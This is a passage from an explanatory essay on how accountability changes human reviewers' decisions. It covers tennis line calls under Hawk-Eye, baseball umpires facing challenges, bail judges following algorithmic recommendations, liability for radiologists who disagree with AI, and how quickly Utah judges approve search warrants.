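Neither change is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.052 and p = 0.256). The evidence for a shift is that errors on balls just outside the line rose by 14.5 points relative to errors on balls up to 40 mm inside it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034).

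The shift is smaller across all balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, most of which are easier to judge. The table gives the unadjusted error rates.

| Balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, called "in" (misses) | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Landed in, called "out" (false alarms) | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| All mistaken calls | 13.9% | 12.5% |

After adjustment, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8. The true change could plausibly range from a fall of nearly three points to a rise of half a point. This is good evidence that officials didn't become much more careless once a machine could catch their mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they became more accurate. The error rates in the table give a detection ability (d′) of about 2.2 without review and 2.3 with it, a difference small enough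 to be due to chance.

The 2024 version of the study found that review reduced overall errors on close calls, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of baseball umpires. The November 2026 version claims only that accuracy did not decline.

### Fear of an argument, or a lesson learned

The threshold rule for reviewers explains how a penalty for one kind of error could produce this shift. An official who minds both mistakes equally should call a ball "out" whenever she thinks it was probably out. If a mistaken "out" becomes one and a half times as bad for her as a mistaken "in", she should call "out" only when she is more than 60% sure. She will then call a ball "in" when she thinks there is a 55% chance that it was out, giving the answer she believes is probably wrong even though she is paying full attention and following her incentives.

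Review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who only wanted fewer reversals had reason to call more balls "out". Officials instead shifted toward calling balls "in". If concern about reversals explains that shift, they must have found a reversed "out" call considerably more unpleasant than a reversed "in" call.

Officials may also have learned that they had been too strict. People tend to misjudge where a fast-moving object lands, and before review, officials called only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in". With review, they called 49.0% "in", which is closer to the right proportion if about half of such balls really are in. The shift grew over several months, which could equally mean that officials were learning or that they were becoming more wary of arguments. A leading official from the time told the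 researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls "in".

Almog and colleagues also found that after Hawk-Eye reversed a call during a match, the crew made the same call less often on close balls. This shift was 8.9 points larger for each additional reversed "out" than for each additional reversed "in" (p = 0.032), which suggests that officials particularly disliked wrongly stopping play.

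This asymmetry is less certain after accounting for the effect of being challenged at all. The shift was 11.5 points larger after a reversed "out" than after an "out" that Hawk-Eye upheld, and 6.7 points larger after a reversed "in" than after an upheld "in". The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Players also choose which calls to challenge, so reversals don't occur at random.

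### Serves and slower shots

Officials seem to have responded differently to serves, which averaged 150 km/h, and to other shots, which averaged 83 km/h. Before review, the error rate for other shots within 100 mm of the line was 13.6%. With review, it was 2.3 percentage points lower (standard error 1.2, just short of significance at the usual level). The overall error rate for serves did not change.

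The average for serves combines two opposite changes, both statistically significant. Officials' error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points on serves that landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line. On serves within 20 mm, it rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32% before review.

One possible explanation is that officials watched more closely after review began, which could have improved their calls on slower shots and on serves that were not too close to the line. On the fastest and closest balls, where looking harder might not help, they may have chosen the call that was less likely to cause an argument. Learning alone does not easily explain the increase in errors on the closest serves, because officials who had corrected a bias should have made fewer mistakes.

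### When the remaining errors are the costlier kind

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might estimate its value by applying the system's correction rates to the mistakes officials already make. That estimate will be wrong if officials start making different mistakes. Almog and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with what happened. The table shows the errors left uncorrected per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. The last column gives each mistaken "in" ten times the weight of a mistaken "out", a ratio they chose only for illustration.

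| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | All errors | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 64.3 |
| Forecast, if officials hadn't changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 43.6 |
| Result with officials' actual calls | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 45.9 |

If a mistaken "in" and a mistaken "out" are equally bad and correcting them has no downside, review was worth about 32% more than forecast because officials made fewer mistakes. If a mistaken "in" is ten times as bad, review was worth less than forecast, even though fewer errors remained. The forecast is too optimistic whenever a mistaken "in" is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out".

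This difference can change whether the system is worth buying. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, during which officials might make 625 close calls. If a mistaken "out" costs the tournament $400 and a mistaken "in" costs $4,000, the savings would be about $51,800 according to the forecast, but only about $46,000 based on officials' actual calls.

Few people would call a mistaken "in" in tennis ten times as bad as a mistaken "out", but passing an unsafe building plan is usually much worse than refusing a safe one. Suppose a city lets developers appeal when an official refuses a plan, and nobody appeals when she approves one. The appeals will expose only her refusals of safe plans. If she responds as the tennis officials did, she will approve more doubtful plans, and the city could end up with fewer wrong decisions but more unsafe buildings.

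### How far the tennis evidence goes

Tournaments did not adopt review at random. Nearly all the matches without it came earlier, so something else may have changed over the same period. When Almog and colleagues used only events they observed both with and without review, the contrast across the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

The data also record the decisions of whole crews, which consisted of up to nine line judges and a chair umpire who could overrule them. Line judges may have changed their calls, or chair umpires may have intervened more or less often. Before review was introduced, television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays to criticise officials. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding immediate public reversal for people whose mistakes were already visible.

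Matches from the quarter-finals onwards matter more to players, but they showed no significant change at any distance from the line. The shift seemed larger in earlier rounds, but Almog and colleagues did not formally compare early and late rounds, and tournaments try to give their best officials the later matches.

### Baseball umpires face a similar system

*Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a comparable system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, after trials that began in 2019. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which helps the pitcher's team; otherwise it is a ball, which helps the batter's. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a tracking system then shows the result publicly.

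Each baseball team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the umpire was right, so players leave many mistakes unchallenged. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) gives the example of Starling Marte, who didn't challenge a third strike in the first inning even though tracking data showed the pitch was outside the strike zone. The call ended the inning with two of his teammates still on base.

Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They separately estimated where umpires drew the edges of the zone, which corresponds to a decision threshold, and how sharply umpires distinguished pitches on either side, which corresponds to detection ability. In 2026 the edges moved inwards by more than expected from the trend in earlier seasons. Sharpness mostly kept improving at the same pace as in previous years.

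Umpires were 33% to 50% less likely than in 2015–2025 to call a pitch outside the zone a strike, depending on the type of pitch. The opposite mistake, calling a pitch inside the zone a ball, showed no consistent change. As in the tennis result, one kind of error changed much more than the other.

It is weaker evidence about accountability, though, because baseball adopted a new definition of the strike zone in the same year. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition when they estimated the position of the edges, but it still arrived together with the threat of challenges. They also calculated every season's error rates against the 2026 zone, so some calls counted as mistakes in earlier seasons may have been correct under the rules at the time.

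The individual reversals all happened in 2026, so the new definition affects this evidence less. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the system had upheld such a call (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance (p = 0.145). Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although small lasting effects remain possible. Public correction seems to have temporarily shifted umpires' threshold for calling a strike, but it didn't consistently make them better at telling balls from strikes.

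### Calls that matter more to the game

Baseball also allows a more direct test of whether higher stakes improve accuracy, because some calls matter far more than others. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, 2021) covers more than three million calls that 127 umpires made between 2008 and 2018. It measures the importance of each call by how much the home team's chance of winning would differ between a ball and a strike, which was about 1.3 percentage points on average.

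Umpires were right about 84% of the time. A call of average importance was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to be correct than a call that made no difference to the game. For the most important 1% of calls, the same estimate implies a gain of at least three percentage points. The estimate compares calls in the same game, so differences in umpires' skill don't distort it.

The importance of a call is hard to separate from the umpire's accountability for it. Baseball monitors its umpires' accuracy and rewards the best with postseason work. Archsmith told Maryland Today, in *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*, that nobody complains much about a wrong call early in a batter's turn, but that people care a lot when the bases are full. He thinks umpires dislike public attention to their mistakes. If he is right, the gain comes at least partly from the consequences for the umpire.

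Some of umpires' greater accuracy at critical moments may not come from greater attention. The 2021 working paper checks whether pitch characteristics such as speed, spin and movement explain the result, but the characteristics it lists do not include where the ball crossed the plate. If pitchers throw fewer borderline pitches at critical moments, umpires will look more accurate without paying closer attention.

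High stakes also make baseball umpires reluctant to decide the outcome. Stanford Magazine's *Do We Shy Away from Pivotal Calls?* describes a study by Etan Green and David Daniels of more than a million pitches. When a batter already had two strikes, and a third would put him out, umpires were up to 19 percentage points less likely to call a strike on pitches at the corners of the strike zone. When he had three balls, and a fourth would let him walk to first base, they became more willing to call a strike. In both cases, umpires shifted their threshold in favour of the call that would let the batter's turn continue.

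Being more careful on important calls also seems to have made umpires less careful on others. According to Archsmith and colleagues, an average amount of importance in earlier calls in the same half-inning (one team's turn to bat) lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. An average amount of expected importance in the calls still to come lowered it by about 0.6 points, as if umpires were saving their attention. Their published 2025 version also reports that effort on earlier decisions increases later errors.

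These two losses total about 0.8 points, more than the 0.5-point gain from the importance of the current call. This rough sum suggests that making every call in a half-inning more important would not make umpires more accurate overall. Important calls in previous innings had no detectable effect on accuracy, so a break of about two minutes seems to have been enough to restore the umpires' attention. Rest may therefore improve accuracy more than higher stakes would.

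## Bail judges who can point to an algorithm's recommendation

Many American judges receive an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether an arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail, whereas tennis officials and baseball umpires make their calls before a machine shows whether they were right. If the decision turns out badly, a judge who followed the recommendation can say so, which gives her *cover*, or protection from blame.

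### What a judge risks

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant without payment or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. If we treat release as approval, a miss is releasing someone who then skips a court date or commits a new crime, and a false alarm is detaining someone who would have done neither.

As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistakes come to light only when she is lenient. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose his job, and jailed defendants are more likely to plead guilty, but the judge suffers none of these consequences.

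Releasing a defendant who then commits a serious crime can end an official's career. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the low bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### How cover changes the threshold

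Earlier, L stood for the reviewer's cost of a miss and K for her cost of a false alarm. If following a recommendation to release someone removes a share c of the blame for a miss, a miss costs the judge only (1 − c)L. By the same threshold rule as before, detaining a defendant who has probability p of misbehaving is then cheaper for her when

p > K / (K + (1 − c)L).

With K = 10, L = 100 and no cover, the threshold is about 9%. If cover removes 90% of the blame, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. The judge will then release a defendant who she thinks has a 40% chance of misbehaving, even though she has learned nothing new about him and, without the recommendation, would have detained him even at a 10% chance.

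Complete cover also cancels the effect of higher stakes. If L rises to 1,000 while c stays at 0.9, the threshold falls back to about 9%. But if c = 1, the threshold is 100% however large L becomes, and the judge has no selfish reason to detain anyone the algorithm recommends releasing. Cover also gives her less reason to look closely at the case. In Lijo's model of checking, cover of 90% has the same effect as leaving nine-tenths of the loss to someone else.

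A recommendation to detain does little to reduce a judge's blame for needless detentions, because they are rarely discovered. But a judge who ignores the recommendation may be blamed more for a miss. If ignoring it doubles L from 100 to 200, the threshold for detention drops from 9% to just under 5%.

Cover from blame can improve decisions. Suppose a needless detention does society 50 units of harm and a bad release does 100. A judge should then detain a defendant when the chance of a bad release is above 33%. If she feels only 10 of the 50 units but all 100 from a bad release, she will detain at 9%. Cover that removes 80% of what she feels for a bad release would raise her threshold to 33%. The same cover would do harm in an office where reviewers already approve too readily. For example, a building official who feels little of the harm from a collapse would become even more willing to accept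 an engineer's recommendation.

### New recommendations in Kentucky

The effect of having a recommendation to point to is usually hard to measure, because institutions tend to introduce an algorithm's predictions and its recommendations together. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found an exception in Kentucky. The state calculated risk in the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but introduced recommendations partway through.

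A court employee called a pretrial officer scored each defendant on 12 questions and described the case to a judge by telephone. For example, a defendant would get 7 points for having another case pending and 2 points each for a missed court date, a previous minor conviction and a history of drug abuse. The total of 13 counted as moderate risk, and one more point, for having no reliable means of support, would make him high risk. The judge heard the risk level but not the score, and decided within a few minutes.

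From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law recommended much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants in such cases without money bail. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered scores below 4, but the law's covered scores below 14. Either cut-off could have been applied to the same scores, so the choice was a policy decision.

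Albright analysed more than 130,000 initial bail decisions. The table shows how much more often judges released defendants without money bail once the recommendations began.

| Comparison | Increase (points) | Starting rate | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk ones | 15–16 | 31% | about 50% |
| Cases just below the cut-off, compared with those just above | 6.2 | 16% | about 40% |
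| The same, allowing for judges who had not used the risk levels before | 4.6–6.2 | 16% | 30–40% |
| Minor charges and no risk factors, compared with high-risk cases | about 15 | 66% | 22% |

Under the law, defendants just below the cut-off got lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for those below the cut-off and "high" for those above it, and because more of the high-risk group had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points under the law.

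The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides received the same recommendation. Crossing the boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the effect was smaller before the law because some judges had not been using the levels, then judges had used them in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives the range of 4.6 to 6.2 points.

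Different figures are in circulation because of these corrections. Albright's 2024 version reported a 50% increase for cases near the cut-off, and another working-paper version reported 40%. The 2025 version gives 30–40%.

The lower end of that range is uncertain. The change from 7.9 to 9.9 points is not statistically significant, and the data cover less than three months before the law, so the 80% figure is uncertain too. If judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow an effect of about zero.

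The cases with minor charges and no risk factors provide better evidence. A judge who hears that a defendant has no criminal record and faces a minor charge doesn't need a label to know the risk is low. Yet lenient bail became about 15 points more common in these cases too, so the recommendation probably affected judges in some way other than informing them about risk.

### Was it cover?

Albright suggests that the recommendations gave judges less to lose from lenient mistakes, because the legislature would share the blame. Some officials do attribute their decisions to the law. Judges in New York City, for instance, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

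But judges could have had other reasons to follow the recommendations. Officers told them that a defendant was at moderate risk without telling them how often such defendants misbehaved. A judge who learned that the state considered moderate-risk defendants safe to release might have concluded that they misbehaved less often than she had thought. In that case she did learn about risk from the recommendation, even though the scores stayed the same.

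Judges may also have followed the law because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy, a motive that doesn't depend on fear of blame. Or agreeing with the recommendation may have been easier, since judges had to give a reason for an override and the call lasted only a few minutes.

A general shift towards leniency is a less convincing explanation, because judges did not become noticeably more lenient with high-risk defendants. The law, which ran to about 150 pages and was intended to reduce the jail population, could have caused such a shift. The law also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, but Albright excluded those offences from the analysis.

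Albright's model compares only two possibilities: recommendations inform judges about risk, or they change the cost to judges of each decision. Duty, convenience and fear of blame would all count as costs, so evidence against the first possibility doesn't show which cost changed. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website appropriately attributes the effect to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" and doesn't mention blame. A sharper test would compare decisions where judges had more and less reason to fear blame. If recommendations affect decisions by protecting judges from blame, they should have had more effect on judges close to an election, or in cases where a new crime would make the news.

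Despite whatever protection the recommendations offered, judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in jail, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The finding about jail numbers is compatible with Albright's result if many of the defendants who no longer had to post money could have paid.

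Albright also cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The effect is large, but the institution is very different, and the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time.

Albright measured how judges decided and not how defendants behaved, so the Kentucky evidence can't show whether the additional releases were mistakes.

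### Judges facing re-election

Judges have more to lose from a bad release when they face an election. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared judges facing competitive partisan elections with colleagues who were not up for re-election. Just before an election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and the rates at which defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little.

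The data cover 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, before 55 judges, 17 of whom ran for election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. Judges normally released 67% of these defendants, so they had plenty of room to follow its recommendations more often. Judges who ran and judges who didn't saw similar defendants, so it is unlikely that the candidates had more dangerous cases.

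The return to normal suggests that the candidates hadn't come to trust the algorithm more. They seem to have wanted to avoid a scandal for a few months. But this could have changed their decisions even if they weren't using the algorithm as cover. A judge who fears a scandal has a larger L and therefore a lower threshold for detention, so she will detain more high-risk defendants whether or not an algorithm recommends it. The recommendation has a separate effect only if contradicting it would make a scandal worse, for example because an opponent could quote the risk score. Defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing would help to distinguish these explanations. A general fear of scandal should make judges harsher with them too, whereas a judge looking for cover could still release them safely.

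Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result supports that conclusion less than it may seem to, because judges could have chosen the right people to detain without clearly changing the overall misconduct rate. If the candidates' 9,513 cases were spread evenly over the period, they heard about 865 in the quarter before the election, of which about 170 came with a recommendation to detain. If they detained 17 more of those 170 defendants than usual, and half of the 17 would have misbehaved if released, misconduct among all 865 would fall by only one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

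### Most overrides made decisions worse

Following an algorithm more often is harmful only if the judge would otherwise have corrected its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city corrected such mistakes.

The researchers first had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges received cases more or less at random, so each saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. The researchers used the most lenient judges' records to see how defendants with a given risk score behave when nearly all of them go free, and from this estimated how the whole group would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct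 there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This comparison separates detection ability from the decision threshold because the judge and the algorithm have the same release rate. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she preferred to release more people would do exactly as well as the algorithm. She would do worse only if she was worse at telling who would misbehave.

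By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges would be hard to pick out in advance because their political affiliations and years of experience were similar to the others', though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

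Weaker judges were also more likely to overreact when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more people who were plainly low-risk, with no detectable reduction in misconduct at a given release rate. Albright notes that such a crime may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. It may also just make violence easier to imagine.

Most of these judges would have made better decisions if they had deferred to the algorithm more, so any protection from blame that encouraged them to defer would have been useful. But that protection is just as strong when the recommendation is wrong. It therefore discourages the good overrides of the best 10% along with the bad ones, unless those judges are confident enough in their own information to risk being blamed.

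The result also depends on the algorithm being better than the people who check it. A reviewer who is supposed to catch an AI's mistakes is useful only where she has information the AI lacks. If she follows its recommendation to protect herself, her approval adds nothing, although the decisions may still be better on average than her own would have been.

### Do people blame reviewers for disagreeing with an AI?

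The argument that a recommendation gives a reviewer cover assumes that people blame her less if she followed it, and perhaps more if she rejected it. Experiments with mock jurors test this assumption for doctors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Bernstein and colleagues, in which participants judged a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer.

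2 Minute Medicine (2025) reports that in the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, 73% did. The pattern was similar for lung cancer, with 79% siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and about 64% or 65% otherwise.

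Radiologists therefore faced clear blame for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right, but got little protection from agreeing with one that was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, agreement reduced the share of verdicts against the radiologist by about 11%. If c were only 0.11, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 9% to only 10%, not 50%. A verdict is only part of the blame a professional may face, but this suggests that an AI's agreement could do little to protect them.

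The extra blame for disagreeing with the AI may also be reasonable. If the AI found the bleed, it must have been visible in some form on the scan, and jurors could take that as evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it. They may have been punishing the radiologist more for seeming careless than for disagreeing with the AI.

Learning how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong made participants more forgiving. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, only 34% of participants given this information sided with the patient. Bernstein and colleagues could not give participants as much detail as real jurors would hear, so the percentages may differ in a courtroom.

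The radiologist's routine also affects how jurors judge her. In a follow-up that Penn State reports, mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Some read that she had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that she had examined it first without the AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that jurors sided with the patient more often when she had read the scan only once. A hospital could therefore make it less risky for its radiologists to disagree with the AI by having them examine each scan before they see its result, although this takes more of their time.

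Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked mock jurors about doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treatment. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect them in the same way. Protection from blame may therefore depend on whether a recommendation agrees with standard practice. A judge who follows a recommendation written into state law is unusually well protected.

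People who want to impress an employer may be reluctant to be seen relying on an algorithm. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog hired remote workers to categorise images with the help of an AI, and an evaluator's feedback affected their chances of further work. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often and their accuracy fell. They feared that relying on it heavily would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

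A jury hears about a case because a patient has been harmed, and it learns whether the AI was right. Almog's evaluators, by contrast, had no such harm to explain and were deciding whether a worker was worth keeping. A radiologist who mainly fears a lawsuit has reason to agree with an AI that flags a scan, but one trying to earn a permanent post may want to show that she can work without it.

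## Judges who approve search warrants

A judge who approves a search warrant usually hears no more about it, whereas a bail judge may learn of a mistake from the news. A search warrant is a court order that allows police to search a person or place, or to seize something. To get one, an officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, that explains why the search should turn up evidence of a crime. The person to be searched doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer there to oppose it. The judge reads the affidavit and approves or refuses the search in advance.

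A judge reviewing a warrant application is in much the same position as a building official checking a developer's plan. In both cases, the applicant wants approval and has chosen which facts to include, and nobody argues the other side.

The legal test, called probable cause, is a threshold for how likely it must be that police will find evidence, but courts have declined to put a number on it. A 1982 survey asked 166 judges how certain they needed to be, and their answers averaged about 45% and ranged from 10% to 90%. A miss here means approving an application that fails the test, and a false alarm means refusing one that meets it. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the judge missed a flaw, because a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong.

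### Three minutes per application

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that nearly 120 Utah judges received between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's electronic system alerts the judge on call by text or email, at any hour. It records to the second when she opens an application and when she decides, so the researchers could measure how long each review took. The table gives times in minutes and seconds, with averages that leave out 17 extreme cases.

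| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. Review was already fast before it became electronic. Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study, and these lasted a median of two minutes and twelve seconds, even with an observer present.

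The Utah judiciary disputes the newer findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says that it told the researchers about inaccurate data almost a year before publication and that they did not make the corrections it suggested. It also cites its own data, according to which judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

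The average can be 12 minutes when the median is three, for example if a judge spends three minutes on each of nine applications and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes. Earlier Utah figures show the same pattern. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that a year's approvals took about eight minutes on average, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three minutes.

The recorded times should, if anything, overstate how long judges spent reading, because the clock runs while the application is open and while the judge prepares the warrant. However, some judges said the software had logged them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock and made some times too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign of this but acknowledge that their data probably wouldn't show it.

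### Did the judges read the applications?

The researchers counted the words in each approved affidavit and compared the count with the review time. The correlation was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no stronger when they used software to count only the words that described the facts of the case. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

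But a few very long recorded times can hide a real relationship. When the researchers adjusted for the judge, the type of crime and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute of review time. Suppose the length of affidavits has a standard deviation of 1,000 words. At a minute per 600 words, length would account for a standard deviation of about 1.7 minutes in review time. If the recorded times had a standard deviation of 24 minutes, because judges sometimes left applications open, the correlation would be 1.7/24, or about 0.07. So judges could be spending longer on longer affidavits and still produce the correlation the researchers found.

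Median times, which extreme cases barely affect, suggest that they do. The table covers approved applications that concerned only one kind of crime. Its last column divides the median length by the median time, so it is only a rough guide to speed.

| Kind of crime | Median length (words) | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
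| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Much of an affidavit is standard wording or a description of the officer's experience. The part that sets out the facts has a median length of 465 words. An average adult, who reads nonfiction at about 238 words per minute, could read that in about two minutes, and lawyers probably read legal documents faster. A judge who takes the median time can therefore read the facts once, but has little time left to consider whether they justify searching for every item on the officer's list.

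The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The researchers identified 1,863 applications that judges approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and routine requests for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers. The median approval took 43 seconds, and the median application was 1,008 words long, including 438 words of facts. To read just the facts in that time, a judge would have to read about 610 words per minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word.

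de Figueiredo and colleagues also tested whether routine work explained the short times overall. Without the drunk-driving applications, the median time for an approval rose from 2:50 to 3:11. Leaving out resubmissions raised it to 2:53. Removing affidavits that were nearly identical to others lowered it slightly, to 2:39. Repetitive applications therefore explain little of the speed, although an experienced judge may quickly recognise a familiar situation even when the wording is new.

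### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose two judges in different counties each refuse six of 100 warrant applications. In the first county, officers know that the judge reads carefully, so they send only six bad applications, and she refuses them all. In the second, officers send 30 bad applications, and the judge refuses only six of them. Both judges approve 94% of applications, but the second has approved 24 searches that she should have refused.

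Officers have reason to send good applications, because they lose time when a judge refuses one and a court may later exclude evidence from an invalid search. Prosecutors in some Utah districts also check applications before submission, although the Libertas Institute, a think tank that has criticised the speed of approvals, says this isn't required and doesn't always happen. A judge can therefore prevent bad searches without refusing many applications, if officers drop weak requests because they expect her to read them.

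The 98% figure is particularly weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Judges initially refused, or officers withdrew, 10% of applications, and about seven in ten of those later succeeded. If a judge sends back an application because it lacks an address, and approves it once the officer adds one, her review has worked. The researchers couldn't check how often officers made real improvements, because Utah's courts don't keep the text of refused or withdrawn applications.

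Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If they received similar applications, either the strict judges refused many sound ones or the lenient judges approved many bad ones. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If the strict judges received fewer weak applications as a result, the difference in standards is even larger than it appears from the approval rates.

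This still doesn't show which judges were right. Judges who disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires will refuse different numbers of applications even if they read with equal care. The researchers also had to infer from duty schedules which judge had refused each application, and they left out two districts where they couldn't.

Judges took more than twice as long to refuse a warrant as to approve one. Careful review might be expected to make refusals faster, because a judge can refuse as soon as she finds one missing element but must check every element before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But the longer times are ambiguous, because the system also requires a judge to give a reason for refusing, and the recorded time includes the time she spends doing so.

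The researchers conclude that judges do not simply rubber-stamp applications, since they refuse some, but that they probably miss less obvious flaws. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Máximo Langer finds the researchers' concerns persuasive but notes that they acknowledge nobody knows how long a judge should spend on an application or how many applications deserve approval.

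### Flaws in approved warrants

The researchers read 231 randomly chosen warrants to find out whether judges had approved flawed applications. They judged that most met the standard but that several had little or no basis. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would help to prove. In another, a judge allowed a search of everyone who lived at an internet subscriber's address, based on evidence against that one subscriber. Minor errors, such as missing addresses and unclear text, were more common.

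They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved in under a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, for which the officer had written a justification of nearly 2,700 words. Another took 39 seconds to approve the search of a phone. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the judge seems to have reused his wording, so the warrant authorised the seizure of "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without naming its owner. Taken literally, it would have covered any phone that fit the description.

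These examples show that judges approve some flawed applications, but not how often, because the researchers give no count of serious errors. The researchers also don't compare error rates in fast and slow reviews, and they expected to find problems in the fastest ones, which could have influenced what they noticed. Without the text of the refused applications, they couldn't count false alarms, so the study can't measure the judges' detection ability.

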